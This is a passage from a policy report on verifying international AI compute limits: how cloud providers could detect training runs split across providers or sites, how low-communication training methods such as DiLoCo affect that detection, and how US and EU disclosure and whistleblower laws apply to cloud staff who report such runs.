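Only the 2024 proposal would have produced routine records of individual training runs. Under the two rules in force, the government learns more about who can use the chips than about what those users do with them. An inspectorate checking compliance with an international limit would need records of both, and would have to cover US and European developers as well as Chinese ones.

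### Reasons to know less

A duty to ask about ownership can also lead people to avoid learning the answer. The November rule depends on "knowledge", which US export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer such awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a manager isn't protected by telling her sales staff never to ask about parent companies. But deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. Staff may phone instead of emailing, or use a form that asks for the customer's country of registration but not its parent's.

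Chip suppliers now restrict rentals to Chinese companies more than the law does. Nvidia had already said that it wouldn't sell to providers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told smaller GPU clouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. A provider could lawfully rent 400 H100s to a Chinese start-up, because that is below the legal threshold, but lose access to new chips if it admitted this. An employee who mentioned the start-up to an inspector would therefore put her employer's chip supply at risk, even though the start-up had broken no rule.

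Many owners seem to be giving up Chinese customers instead of hiding them. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres are courting American customers. Market reports pick up these sales because the sellers advertise. The reports can't show how often providers move a Chinese customer's contract to a new company in a third country, because a provider would do that quietly.

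People who know about earlier rentals now have another reason not to discuss them. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether past arrangements for Chinese companies were legal. A salesperson who rented GB300s to a Chinese developer in the spring of 2026 probably believed she was acting lawfully, but she may now worry that describing the deal would expose her or her employer to a US investigation. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 in Thailand, the people who could confirm it have more reason to stay silent than they did in July.

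Governments may discourage them too. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Thailand could respond by investigating its data centres, or it could prefer that nobody there announce a violation. China has threatened countermeasures against the rule, so an engineer with family or future work in China might hesitate to help enforce it.

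Much of this reluctance arises because one country wrote the rules against another. Allison and Triolo suggested in 2024 that developers could instead report their training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information on agreed terms. Cloud companies would confirm that a customer had filed its notification without sending details of the run to Washington. A compliance officer in Bangkok would then have to check that a Chinese developer had notified Beijing, which she could do without accusing her customer of anything. The arrangement would depend on China taking part and passing on what it received.

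## Runs split across several providers

Many developers rent from several cloud companies at once. Staff at each company may know a good deal about their part of a training run, but they can't see the other companies' records, so they can't tell how large the whole run is.

### Why developers use several providers

Developers usually have ordinary business reasons for using several providers. A leading developer may need more chips than one company can deliver, and it can get better prices if its suppliers have to compete. OpenAI, for example, relied on Microsoft Azure for GPT-4 and has since signed a large contract with CoreWeave. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres but couldn't get financing on competitive terms, so it turned to renting and to buying chips from many vendors. A CoreWeave engineer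 who hears that OpenAI also uses Microsoft's chips therefore has no reason to find that suspicious.

A provider's staff wouldn't know what a developer runs on another provider's machines, even if they work closely with the developer. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a new protocol for moving data between chips in training clusters, which OpenAI developed with Microsoft and four chip makers. Some Microsoft engineers probably know in detail how OpenAI's clusters exchange data, but they wouldn't know what OpenAI is running elsewhere. A developer could train its main model with one provider, run experiments with another and serve users from a third, whose staff could truthfully tell an inspector that they had seen no training.

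A run can also span several of one provider's sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centres in the two places as part of a network that supports a single job. Microsoft's staff can measure the traffic at both ends, so Heim and colleagues think a run spread over one provider's sites is relatively easy to detect. They expect detection to be much harder when several providers each hold part of the data.

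One concern is compute structuring, which means dividing a training run so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. The name comes from finance, where people break a large payment into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. To staff at one cloud company, a run split to avoid a report may look the same as one split because chips were scarce. If a treaty limited the total number of operations in a run, a developer that exceeded the limit would break the treaty whatever its reason for splitting the run.

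### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find such runs in providers' records. They argue from assumptions and report no experiment, so nobody knows how often the method would miss a run or flag an innocent customer. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
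2. Providers can measure each job's size, duration and network traffic without reading customer content.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs, and who owns them, to one another or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish training in a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist aim to make a hidden run take at least three years, rather than to make it impossible. They assume that other developers would have moved ahead by then. For the measurements, they rely on Heim and colleagues, whose own evidence is thin. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share reports only partially today, and they expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure.

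Each provider starts by testing every job in three ways:

| Test | How the provider gets the figure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Compute accounting | 10^24, if the legal limit is 10^26 |
| Operations per second | Total operations divided by the job's duration | Low enough that a frontier run would take three to four years |
| Bandwidth between machines | Network records | About the speed of the best connections between AI chips |

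A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that reaches one or two thresholds counts as "potentially training". The threshold for total operations is a hundredth of the legal limit because the provider has to record the parts of a run before anyone can add them up.

The method then combines each customer's jobs. If jobs ran one after another, it adds their operations and calculates their combined speed, repeating this for every period between the customer's earliest and latest jobs. If jobs ran at the same time, it adds them only when they exchanged more than a certain amount of data, because jobs that train separate models don't need to share corrections. It also checks combinations of sequential and simultaneous jobs. A customer is due for an inspection if its total operations reach the legal limit or its combined speed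 reaches the speed limit. If providers pool their reports, the same calculations can include jobs run at different providers.

The method adds up jobs that ran one after another without requiring evidence that the later ones continued the earlier ones. A company that trained small, unrelated models continuously on 10,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would therefore reach a total of 10^26 operations in just under a year, as if it had trained one large model in stages.

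Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help the customer, because a disguise can add activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Rahman and Tajdari's point that providers need to classify their own jobs is only a limited objection to the method as written, which flags jobs by size alone. This objection would matter much more if a regulator used a classifier to shorten the list of flagged customers, which would probably be long.

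### Adding up four shares

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among four providers:

- 10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 operations at each provider
- At 34% utilisation, this takes about 9,550 H100s at each provider for 90 days
- 2.5 × 10^25 ÷ 10^24 = 25 times the flag that Seferis and Fist suggest

A billing clerk at any one provider would calculate that the customer had used a quarter of the limit. But each share is far above the 10^24 flag, so each provider would report its share, and anyone who combined the four reports would get a total of 10^26. The developer would have to split the run into 100 equal shares to bring each one down to the flag. Heim and colleagues expected that avoiding a threshold would take more than ten providers. They thought it would be very hard to find that many with enough chips, and harder still to do so unnoticed.

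The combined total is an estimate because it depends on an assumed utilisation. If actual utilisation was 30% instead of 34%, the four shares add up to about 8.8 × 10^25 and the developer stayed within the limit.

Providers may not need to pool their records if the threshold is lower. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists thresholds in current law, including 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. Each quarter of the example run is two and a half times the EU threshold, so each provider could tell from its own records that the customer had probably crossed it.

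### Who the speed limit would flag

The limit on operations per second would catch far more customers than the limit on total operations. If 10^26 operations must take at least 3.5 years:

- 3.5 years is about 1.1 × 10^8 seconds
- 10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^8) = about 9 × 10^17 operations a second
- 9 × 10^17 ÷ 989 trillion = about 900 H100s at peak speed

About 360 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or five racks, would have the same peak speed. If the provider assumed 34% utilisation instead of peak speed, it would flag a customer only above about 2,700 H100s. Both thresholds are tiny by frontier standards, and many companies that serve a popular model or run large simulations could exceed either one.

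Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs. They think false alarms would do little harm because so few companies can host or pay for frontier training. But a limit of 900 H100s would also flag many companies that could never afford a frontier run. If the legal limit were 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU, the same calculation would give a limit of only about 90 H100s, or about a dozen ordinary servers.

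The US remote access rule of November 2026 has a similar threshold, about 760 H100s, but it is more workable because staff only have to find out who owns the customer. Under Seferis and Fist's method, staff have to work out for every flag whether the customer's jobs belong to one training run, which may require telemetry and the customer's help.

A regulator could reduce the number of flags by assuming that developers are in more of a hurry:

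| Shortest time allowed for 10^26 operations | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 4,300 |
| 18 months | 2,100 |
| 2 years | 1,600 |
| 3.5 years | 900 |

Epoch AI estimated that training for more than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, which would support the first row. However, that estimate comes from a period of rapid progress. Rahman points out that developers could reasonably train for longer if an agreement slowed the whole field down, and he allows about two years in his calculations. An effective treaty would therefore need a stricter speed limit than present conditions suggest, which would flag more customers.

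The thresholds may also have to fall over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

### How many providers, and whose customer

The assumption that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training is plausible for the very largest runs, since few companies have a site comparable to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which Lee studied. But more companies can host a share of a frontier run, and each new generation of chips adds to their number. A quarter of a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 9,550 H100s or 3,800 Blackwell chips for 90 days, and Moonshot's talks in Europe concerned clusters of roughly that size.

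Seferis and Fist write that the exact number of providers isn't significant. It doesn't change the arithmetic, but more providers make the records harder to pool, since each has to keep compatible ones. If one of the four providers in the example stayed out of the scheme, the central body would count 7.5 × 10^25 operations and find no breach.

When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and resells their use to a developer, the developer's total will be too high if both companies report the chips, and too low if each leaves the reporting to the other. The two companies would need to agree on which one reports the chips, and CoreWeave would have to pass on its usage records, possibly without learning who the developer is.

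Pooling also requires providers to recognise the same customer at different companies. Egan and Heim proposed a mechanism for providers to share information and identify a buyer that spreads its purchases among them. They expected each provider to check whether a single company was posing as several of its customers, and thought many probably do this already to enforce their terms. Matching customers across providers is harder because one provider may have a contract with the developer's US parent, another may have one with an Irish subsidiary, and a third may know only a reseller, as can happen when a developer rents abroad through intermediaries.

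Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers to protect privacy. This works only if every provider gives the same developer the same identifier, so someone would have to find out who owns each customer and keep a shared register. A salesperson couldn't do this from her own files, but her notes on who signed the contract might help correct a mistake in the register.

Seferis and Fist think providers might share such information voluntarily before any law requires it. This seems optimistic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers, and each would learn how much business the others were getting. Customers that keep their capacity figures secret may object too. Reports to a central body would be easier to accept, because the providers wouldn't have to show them to one another.

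### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist also expect the parts of a divided run to exchange so much data that providers would notice. That is true of conventional training, in which the copies of a model share their corrections after every round. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection could carry these corrections in under a second only for models of up to about 560 million weights. Companies that train across distant sites lay dedicated fibre instead.

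Epoch AI worked out what a very large run would need if it were split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each link between neighbouring sites would carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost less than 1% as much as building the data centres. If two providers set up such a link between their sites, network engineers at both would know about it months before training began.

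Most customers don't need anything similar. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that cloud scheduling software usually keeps each training job within one region. But Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion weights on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Newer methods need much less traffic. In the best known, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model for many rounds and then sends the others only the overall change in its weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that if the sites wait 500 rounds between exchanges, they send about a 500th as much data, with a small loss of quality.

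*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a later version in which each site sends one of 24 parts of the model after every round, replacing occasional large bursts of data with a steady stream. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, so no site has to wait for a slow or broken one. In tests on models with up to 9 billion weights, the results matched those of conventional training.

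Several teams have now trained models across distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a run across four US regions. Two projects used the ordinary internet, and their developers describe them in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Orion-100B* (Cruz). *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports an experiment on three supercomputers.

| Source | Weights | Sites | Connection | Result |
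|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, with at least eight GPUs each | 0.5 gigabits a second in, 0.11 out | Spent 94.5% of the time computing |
| Cruz | 100 billion | Single GPUs around the world | Ordinary internet | About 65% of data-centre speed in an early, partial run |
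| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | Small model | Three supercomputers | Different at each site | Little time lost to communication, but a worse model |

The supercomputer experiment had the least encouraging result. Its model scored 34.7 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at a single site. Covenant-72B did better, performing roughly as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model trained on nearly twice as much text.

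These runs are still small. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. In December 2025, Epoch AI found a similar gap between the largest internet-based runs and the frontier. Epoch judged frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but thought such projects were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to get enough chips.

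A developer that rents from four large providers already has the chips and has to connect only four sites instead of thousands. Using fewer sites also reduces the loss of quality. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A run divided among a few big clusters is therefore probably closer to being practical than the internet projects suggest, although no published run has tested these methods at frontier scale.

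### Whether anyone would notice the traffic

In Douillard's simulation of eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits a second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. The lower rate amounts to about 9 terabytes a day, less than a tenth of what a 10-gigabit business connection can carry. A provider would have a record of the transfer, but large customers also move terabytes when they back up files or copy training data.

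Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier run with a large and detectable amount of traffic. Bigger models do have larger updates, but compression has improved since the experiments they cite, which involved models with no more than a billion weights. Lidin and colleagues compressed each update by a factor of more than 146, and their contributors exchanged updates about every 21 minutes. With the same compression, each update for a model with a trillion weights would be about 27 gigabytes, which a provider could easily measure but would have difficulty identifying as suspicious.

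They also expect the exchanges to stand out because of their regular timing. That would be true of the original DiLoCo, but not of a run that exchanges data in a steady stream. One provider's network records may also show only that data went to an outside address, not which job received it.

Regular traffic between providers can also have other explanations. In reinforcement learning, a developer could sensibly train on one company's chips and generate answers on another's, because the machines generating answers can use weights that are a few updates old, as Epoch AI notes.

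Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when the parts of a run can train with almost no exchange of data. They suggest that governments would then need AI chips that can produce proof of what they have run. Current training methods still exchange more data than that, but they have made the traffic test much weaker than it was for conventional training.

### What one employee could notice

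Staff would probably get the clearest sign of a split run from a customer's request for help. A support engineer who is asked to speed up transfers to another company's data centre because a training job keeps waiting for them knows that the job also runs outside her employer's data centres. A technician who installs a dedicated fibre link to a competitor's building would have good reason to suspect the same. Neither would know how many chips the other company had supplied.

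A network engineer might notice a steady flow of data out of a cluster that otherwise appears to be training a model. She could record the times and amounts, but only matching records from the provider at the other end would show that two jobs were exchanging updates. Calculating the run's total number of operations requires billing records from every provider, along with agreement on who the customer is.

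The whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues propose avoids part of this difficulty, because the inspectorate would add up the chips across providers. Suppose the developer in the example declares the chips it rents from three providers and leaves out the fourth. Staff at the first three would find nothing wrong with the declaration, but a technician at the fourth could contradict it just by confirming that the developer rented 9,550 H100s there that spring.

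She could do so only if the inspectorate asked her. Baker and colleagues want verification to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. For rented chips, this means questioning staff at every provider that could host part of a run, including providers the developer never mentioned. Rahman notes that splitting a run across more sites requires more people to install and maintain the machines, and that any of them might report the run. When the sites belong to cloud companies, most of these people know less about the run than the developer's own staff, but the developer has less control over them.

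## Limits on telling: disclosure and whistleblower law

A technician who could contradict a developer's declaration also needs someone she can lawfully tell. US privacy law limits her employer's ability to hand over its records, and whistleblower laws determine whether it can dismiss her if she speaks for herself.

### What a US provider may disclose

The main limit on what US providers can disclose is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress wanted to protect communications that the Fourth Amendment might not cover because people had entrusted them to a company. So even if Lu is right that the Constitution lets the government demand a customer's chip count, a provider isn't free to volunteer it.

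The Act applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and the Congressional Research Service gives cloud companies as an example. A company that leases all the equipment in a building to one developer could perhaps argue that it doesn't serve the public.

With some exceptions, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* bars a provider from knowingly giving customer content to anyone. The provider may give records about the customer to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the Code's *Definitions for Chapter* limits to federal, state and local bodies in the United States.

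Read literally, then, the Act stops Amazon from voluntarily reporting Anthropic's chip-hours to the Commerce Department but not to an international inspectorate. A court might disagree, because the Act has a separate exception for records that certain foreign governments order a provider to disclose, which would be unnecessary if providers could already give records to any foreign body. The provider's contract might also forbid reporting to an inspectorate. If a treaty made a US agency collect the reports, the ban would clearly apply.

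| Who receives the information | Customer content | Records about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A US government body | Forbidden without legal process or an exception | Forbidden without legal process or an exception |
| A private person or company | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed by the Act |
| An international inspectorate | Forbidden without an exception | Apparently allowed by the Act |

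Usage data linked to a named customer, such as chip-hours or traffic measurements, probably counts as records, while training data that a customer uploads is probably content. Model weights may also be content, because the Act covers material that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent. But the Act protects the contents of "communications", and a developer might have trouble persuading a court that a set of weights is a communication.

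The exceptions would seldom cover a suspicious training run. A provider may disclose content or records if the customer consents, if disclosure is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life or safety. It may also give law enforcement content that it came across by accident and that appears to concern a crime, but this exception does not cover records, such as the customer's bill. Exceeding a treaty limit would be a crime only if Congress made it one.

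Providers can share statistics more freely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department believes the Act's ban doesn't apply to aggregate data that doesn't identify any customer. Under that reading, a provider could tell the government how many chips all its customers used for training last month. But for a cluster like Project Rainier, which has one main customer, even a total would identify that customer.

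The government can also compel a provider to disclose customer information. Officials can often get basic account records with a subpoena but generally need a warrant for content. They have to know which provider to ask and which customer to ask about, and an employee's tip could supply those names.

### The Cloud Security Act

The Stored Communications Act was an obstacle to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal that US cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out that the reports would include names, addresses and payment details that providers may not give the government without legal process. A regulation can't override a statute, and the emergency powers law behind the proposal is older and more general than the Act. Salgado had directed Google's responses to law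 enforcement, and Litt had been the top lawyer at the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, raised the same conflict.

On June 30, 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (H.R. 9546) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would amend the Stored Communications Act's exceptions for both content and records. The official record lists only one step since then, referral to the House Judiciary Committee, and nobody had reported further progress by early December.

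*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes a bill under which a cloud provider could choose to tell the Commerce Department that it suspects a customer associated with a US adversary of misusing its services. The bill's sponsors argue that Chinese companies can rent US chips that they aren't allowed to buy, and that providers take a legal risk if they report it.

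Moolenaar said the legislation would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the same press release describes only voluntary reports. An earlier draft for the U.S. Congress (2026), dated January 11, did require identity checks on foreign customers, and providers would have sent the results to intelligence agencies when a customer was associated with certain foreign entities. Moolenaar may have been thinking of that version.

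The most detailed objections are to the 2024 proposal, and only some apply to the bill. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, warned that providers would store passports and other sensitive documents, which could endanger journalists and dissidents and attract hackers. It also thought foreign customers might leave US providers for less secure ones. These objections are weaker against the bill, which, as its sponsors describe it, doesn't require providers to collect anything.

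The group's other concerns still apply. It wanted officials to use subpoenas and other legal process to get customer records, but the bill would let a provider hand them over on suspicion alone. The group also complained that the 2024 proposal was vague enough to cover almost any large model. "Suspected misuse", the phrase in the sponsors' press release, could be just as broad. Competition is also a problem, because the hyperscalers sell their own AI models and could report a customer that is also a rival.

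Making reports voluntary has one legal advantage, since it makes a provider less likely to count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment. But the bill would add little to enforcing an international limit, because it wouldn't help a provider report an American developer.

### California's SB 53

The Stored Communications Act restricts providers and doesn't mention employees who act on their own. If an engineer took billing records to the Commerce Department without her employer's permission, a court might have to decide whether the employer had disclosed them. The Cloud Security Act, as its sponsors describe it, would protect a company's decision to report but not an individual employee's.

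Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. Someone who reports a very large training run faces the same difficulty, because US law doesn't cap the size of a run.

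California's SB 53 protects some reports of danger as well as reports of violations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

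Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by a model that escapes control. To be protected when reporting a concern, the employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific danger to the public. That danger must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

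These duties fall only on frontier developers, so most cloud staff don't benefit from them. A company that only rents out chips isn't a frontier developer. Google also trains frontier models, but SB 53 protects reports about "the frontier developer's activities", which most naturally means the employer's own. A Google Cloud engineer who reported Anthropic's training run would probably not be protected. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill that legislators had removed contractors from the protections, so a broad reading seems unlikely.

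One clause might help a few provider employees. It bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, and the definition of "covered employee" doesn't specify who the employer must be. A cloud company's security engineer who guards a developer's weights could argue that the developer's contract with her employer can't prevent her from making such a report. That reading is speculative, and it wouldn't stop her own employer from dismissing her.

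Other employees in California have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place. It protects people who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to certain people at work. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations doesn't violate SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish information, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cloud engineer would rarely know whether a developer had met these requirements.

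Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 sets the bar for a protected report too high and doesn't clearly provide for back pay or damages. But if an employee sues under the law and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

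Congress could also override SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

### Broader protections and rewards

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would cover far more people. Luskin writes that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the AI sector who report a possible security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill's final definitions would determine whether a cloud company's technician counts as working in the AI sector. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

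The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is already in force and better suited to provider staff. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and the staff of suppliers, so it covers a technician who works for the cloud company instead of the developer. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee can report to her company, a national authority or an EU body. She can go public only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

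She could also report a developer for missing a notification deadline under the AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, or when it becomes clear that the model will. A cloud provider's billing records could help show that a developer selling models in the EU had missed the deadline. The Directive generally shields a whistleblower from liability for breaking a confidentiality duty if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. It doesn't shield her from liability for a crime committed to get the information, such as hacking.

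The United States also pays for some tips about sanctions violations and money laundering, through a programme run by FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the informant can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Export controls fall mainly under a different law, so a tip about unlicensed chips probably earns a reward only if it also leads to a sanctions or money-laundering case. In 2025, two senators proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a separate reward programme for tips about export violations.

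| Law or programme | Who is protected or rewarded | Subject | Who may receive the report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | In force, but Congress may override it |
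| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors in the AI sector | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Federal authorities, Congress and supervisors | Proposed |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work, including suppliers' staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities and EU bodies, and sometimes the public | In force for the AI Act since August 2 |
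| FinCEN reward programme | Individuals who supply original information | Sanctions and money-laundering violations | Treasury or Justice Department, with protection for some internal reports | In force |

None of these laws names an international AI inspectorate as a recipient of protected disclosures. An employee who reported to one first might lose the protection she would have had by going to her own government.

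### An invented engineer in Malaysia

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, but its members haven't passed whistleblower laws to go with it. Aina is a network engineer in Johor who works for the Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud provider. While repairing a fault, she notices that 16,000 Blackwell chips have been exchanging data as one job for three months. At 34% utilisation, they could have performed slightly more than 10^26 operations. The customer is an American developer, and its published declaration doesn't mention Johor.

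Her suspicion is reasonable, but the chips may have trained two smaller models in succession.

| Law or programme | Would it help Aina? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. She works outside California for a company that isn't a frontier developer, and her job is to maintain the network |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Doubtful even if Congress passes it, because she works abroad |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | She could report a suspected AI Act breach to an EU body, but a European court could probably do little about a dismissal in Johor |
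| FinCEN reward programme | No, because an undeclared run by an American developer isn't a sanctions violation |
| Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 | Only if the run involved an offence under Malaysian law and she reported it to a Malaysian enforcement agency |

Aina works outside the United States, which is a serious obstacle under US law. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a US appeals court rejected a retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. The claimant was an Argentine who had worked for the company's subsidiaries in Latin America, and Aina's position would be very similar.

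Malaysian employment law gives her some protection, because an employer needs just cause to dismiss someone. But her employer could argue that breaking her confidentiality agreement was just cause.

Aina's position would change somewhat if the customer were a Chinese company and the data centre lacked the licence that the November 2026 rule requires. US officials would then have a violation to investigate, and the Cloud Security Act, if Congress passed it, might let the provider report the customer. Living abroad doesn't in itself disqualify an informant, so she might also earn a reward if the case led to sanctions penalties, though she could lose her job long before receiving it.

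### What a treaty would have to add

For a treaty to protect Aina, its members would have to change their own laws, since a court in Johor would normally apply Malaysian law to her dismissal. Those laws would need to do several things:

- Cover anyone who learns about a run through work, including contractors and employees of foreign subsidiaries.
- Name the inspectorate as a permitted recipient, so that she doesn't have to guess which government to trust.
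- Protect a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong.
- Override confidentiality agreements for a short list of facts, such as the customer's name, the site, the number of chips and the dates.
- Let a local court order her employer to reinstate or compensate her.

The list of facts could be short because the inspectorate wouldn't need the customer's code or weights from cloud staff. Developers would probably resist a rule that let staff hand over either.

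US providers' records would need a separate solution if a US agency collected them for the inspectorate. Congress could add an exception to the Stored Communications Act. The Act already allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so the treaty could instead require developers to consent to disclosure whenever they rent a large cluster. Advance consent would also remove much of the provider's contractual risk.

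Existing treaty proposals focus on employees whose own government wants to silence them. Scher and Thiergart's suggestions, such as asylum, would be vital to an engineer whose government had helped to hide the run. Aina's problem is more ordinary, since she may need a new job and a lawyer in Johor rather than asylum.

Baker and colleagues point to the US securities regulator's success with tips, but that regulator pays rewards from the fines it collects. An inspectorate might have no power to impose fines, so members would need to pay into a fund. The fund could cover a witness's lost wages while her case was pending, even if her report turned out to be mistaken.

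The equal-length visits that Baker and colleagues propose might help Aina more than a right to sue, because they would hide who had spoken. But her employer might still identify her if the inspectorate's first question afterwards was about a fault that only she had repaired.
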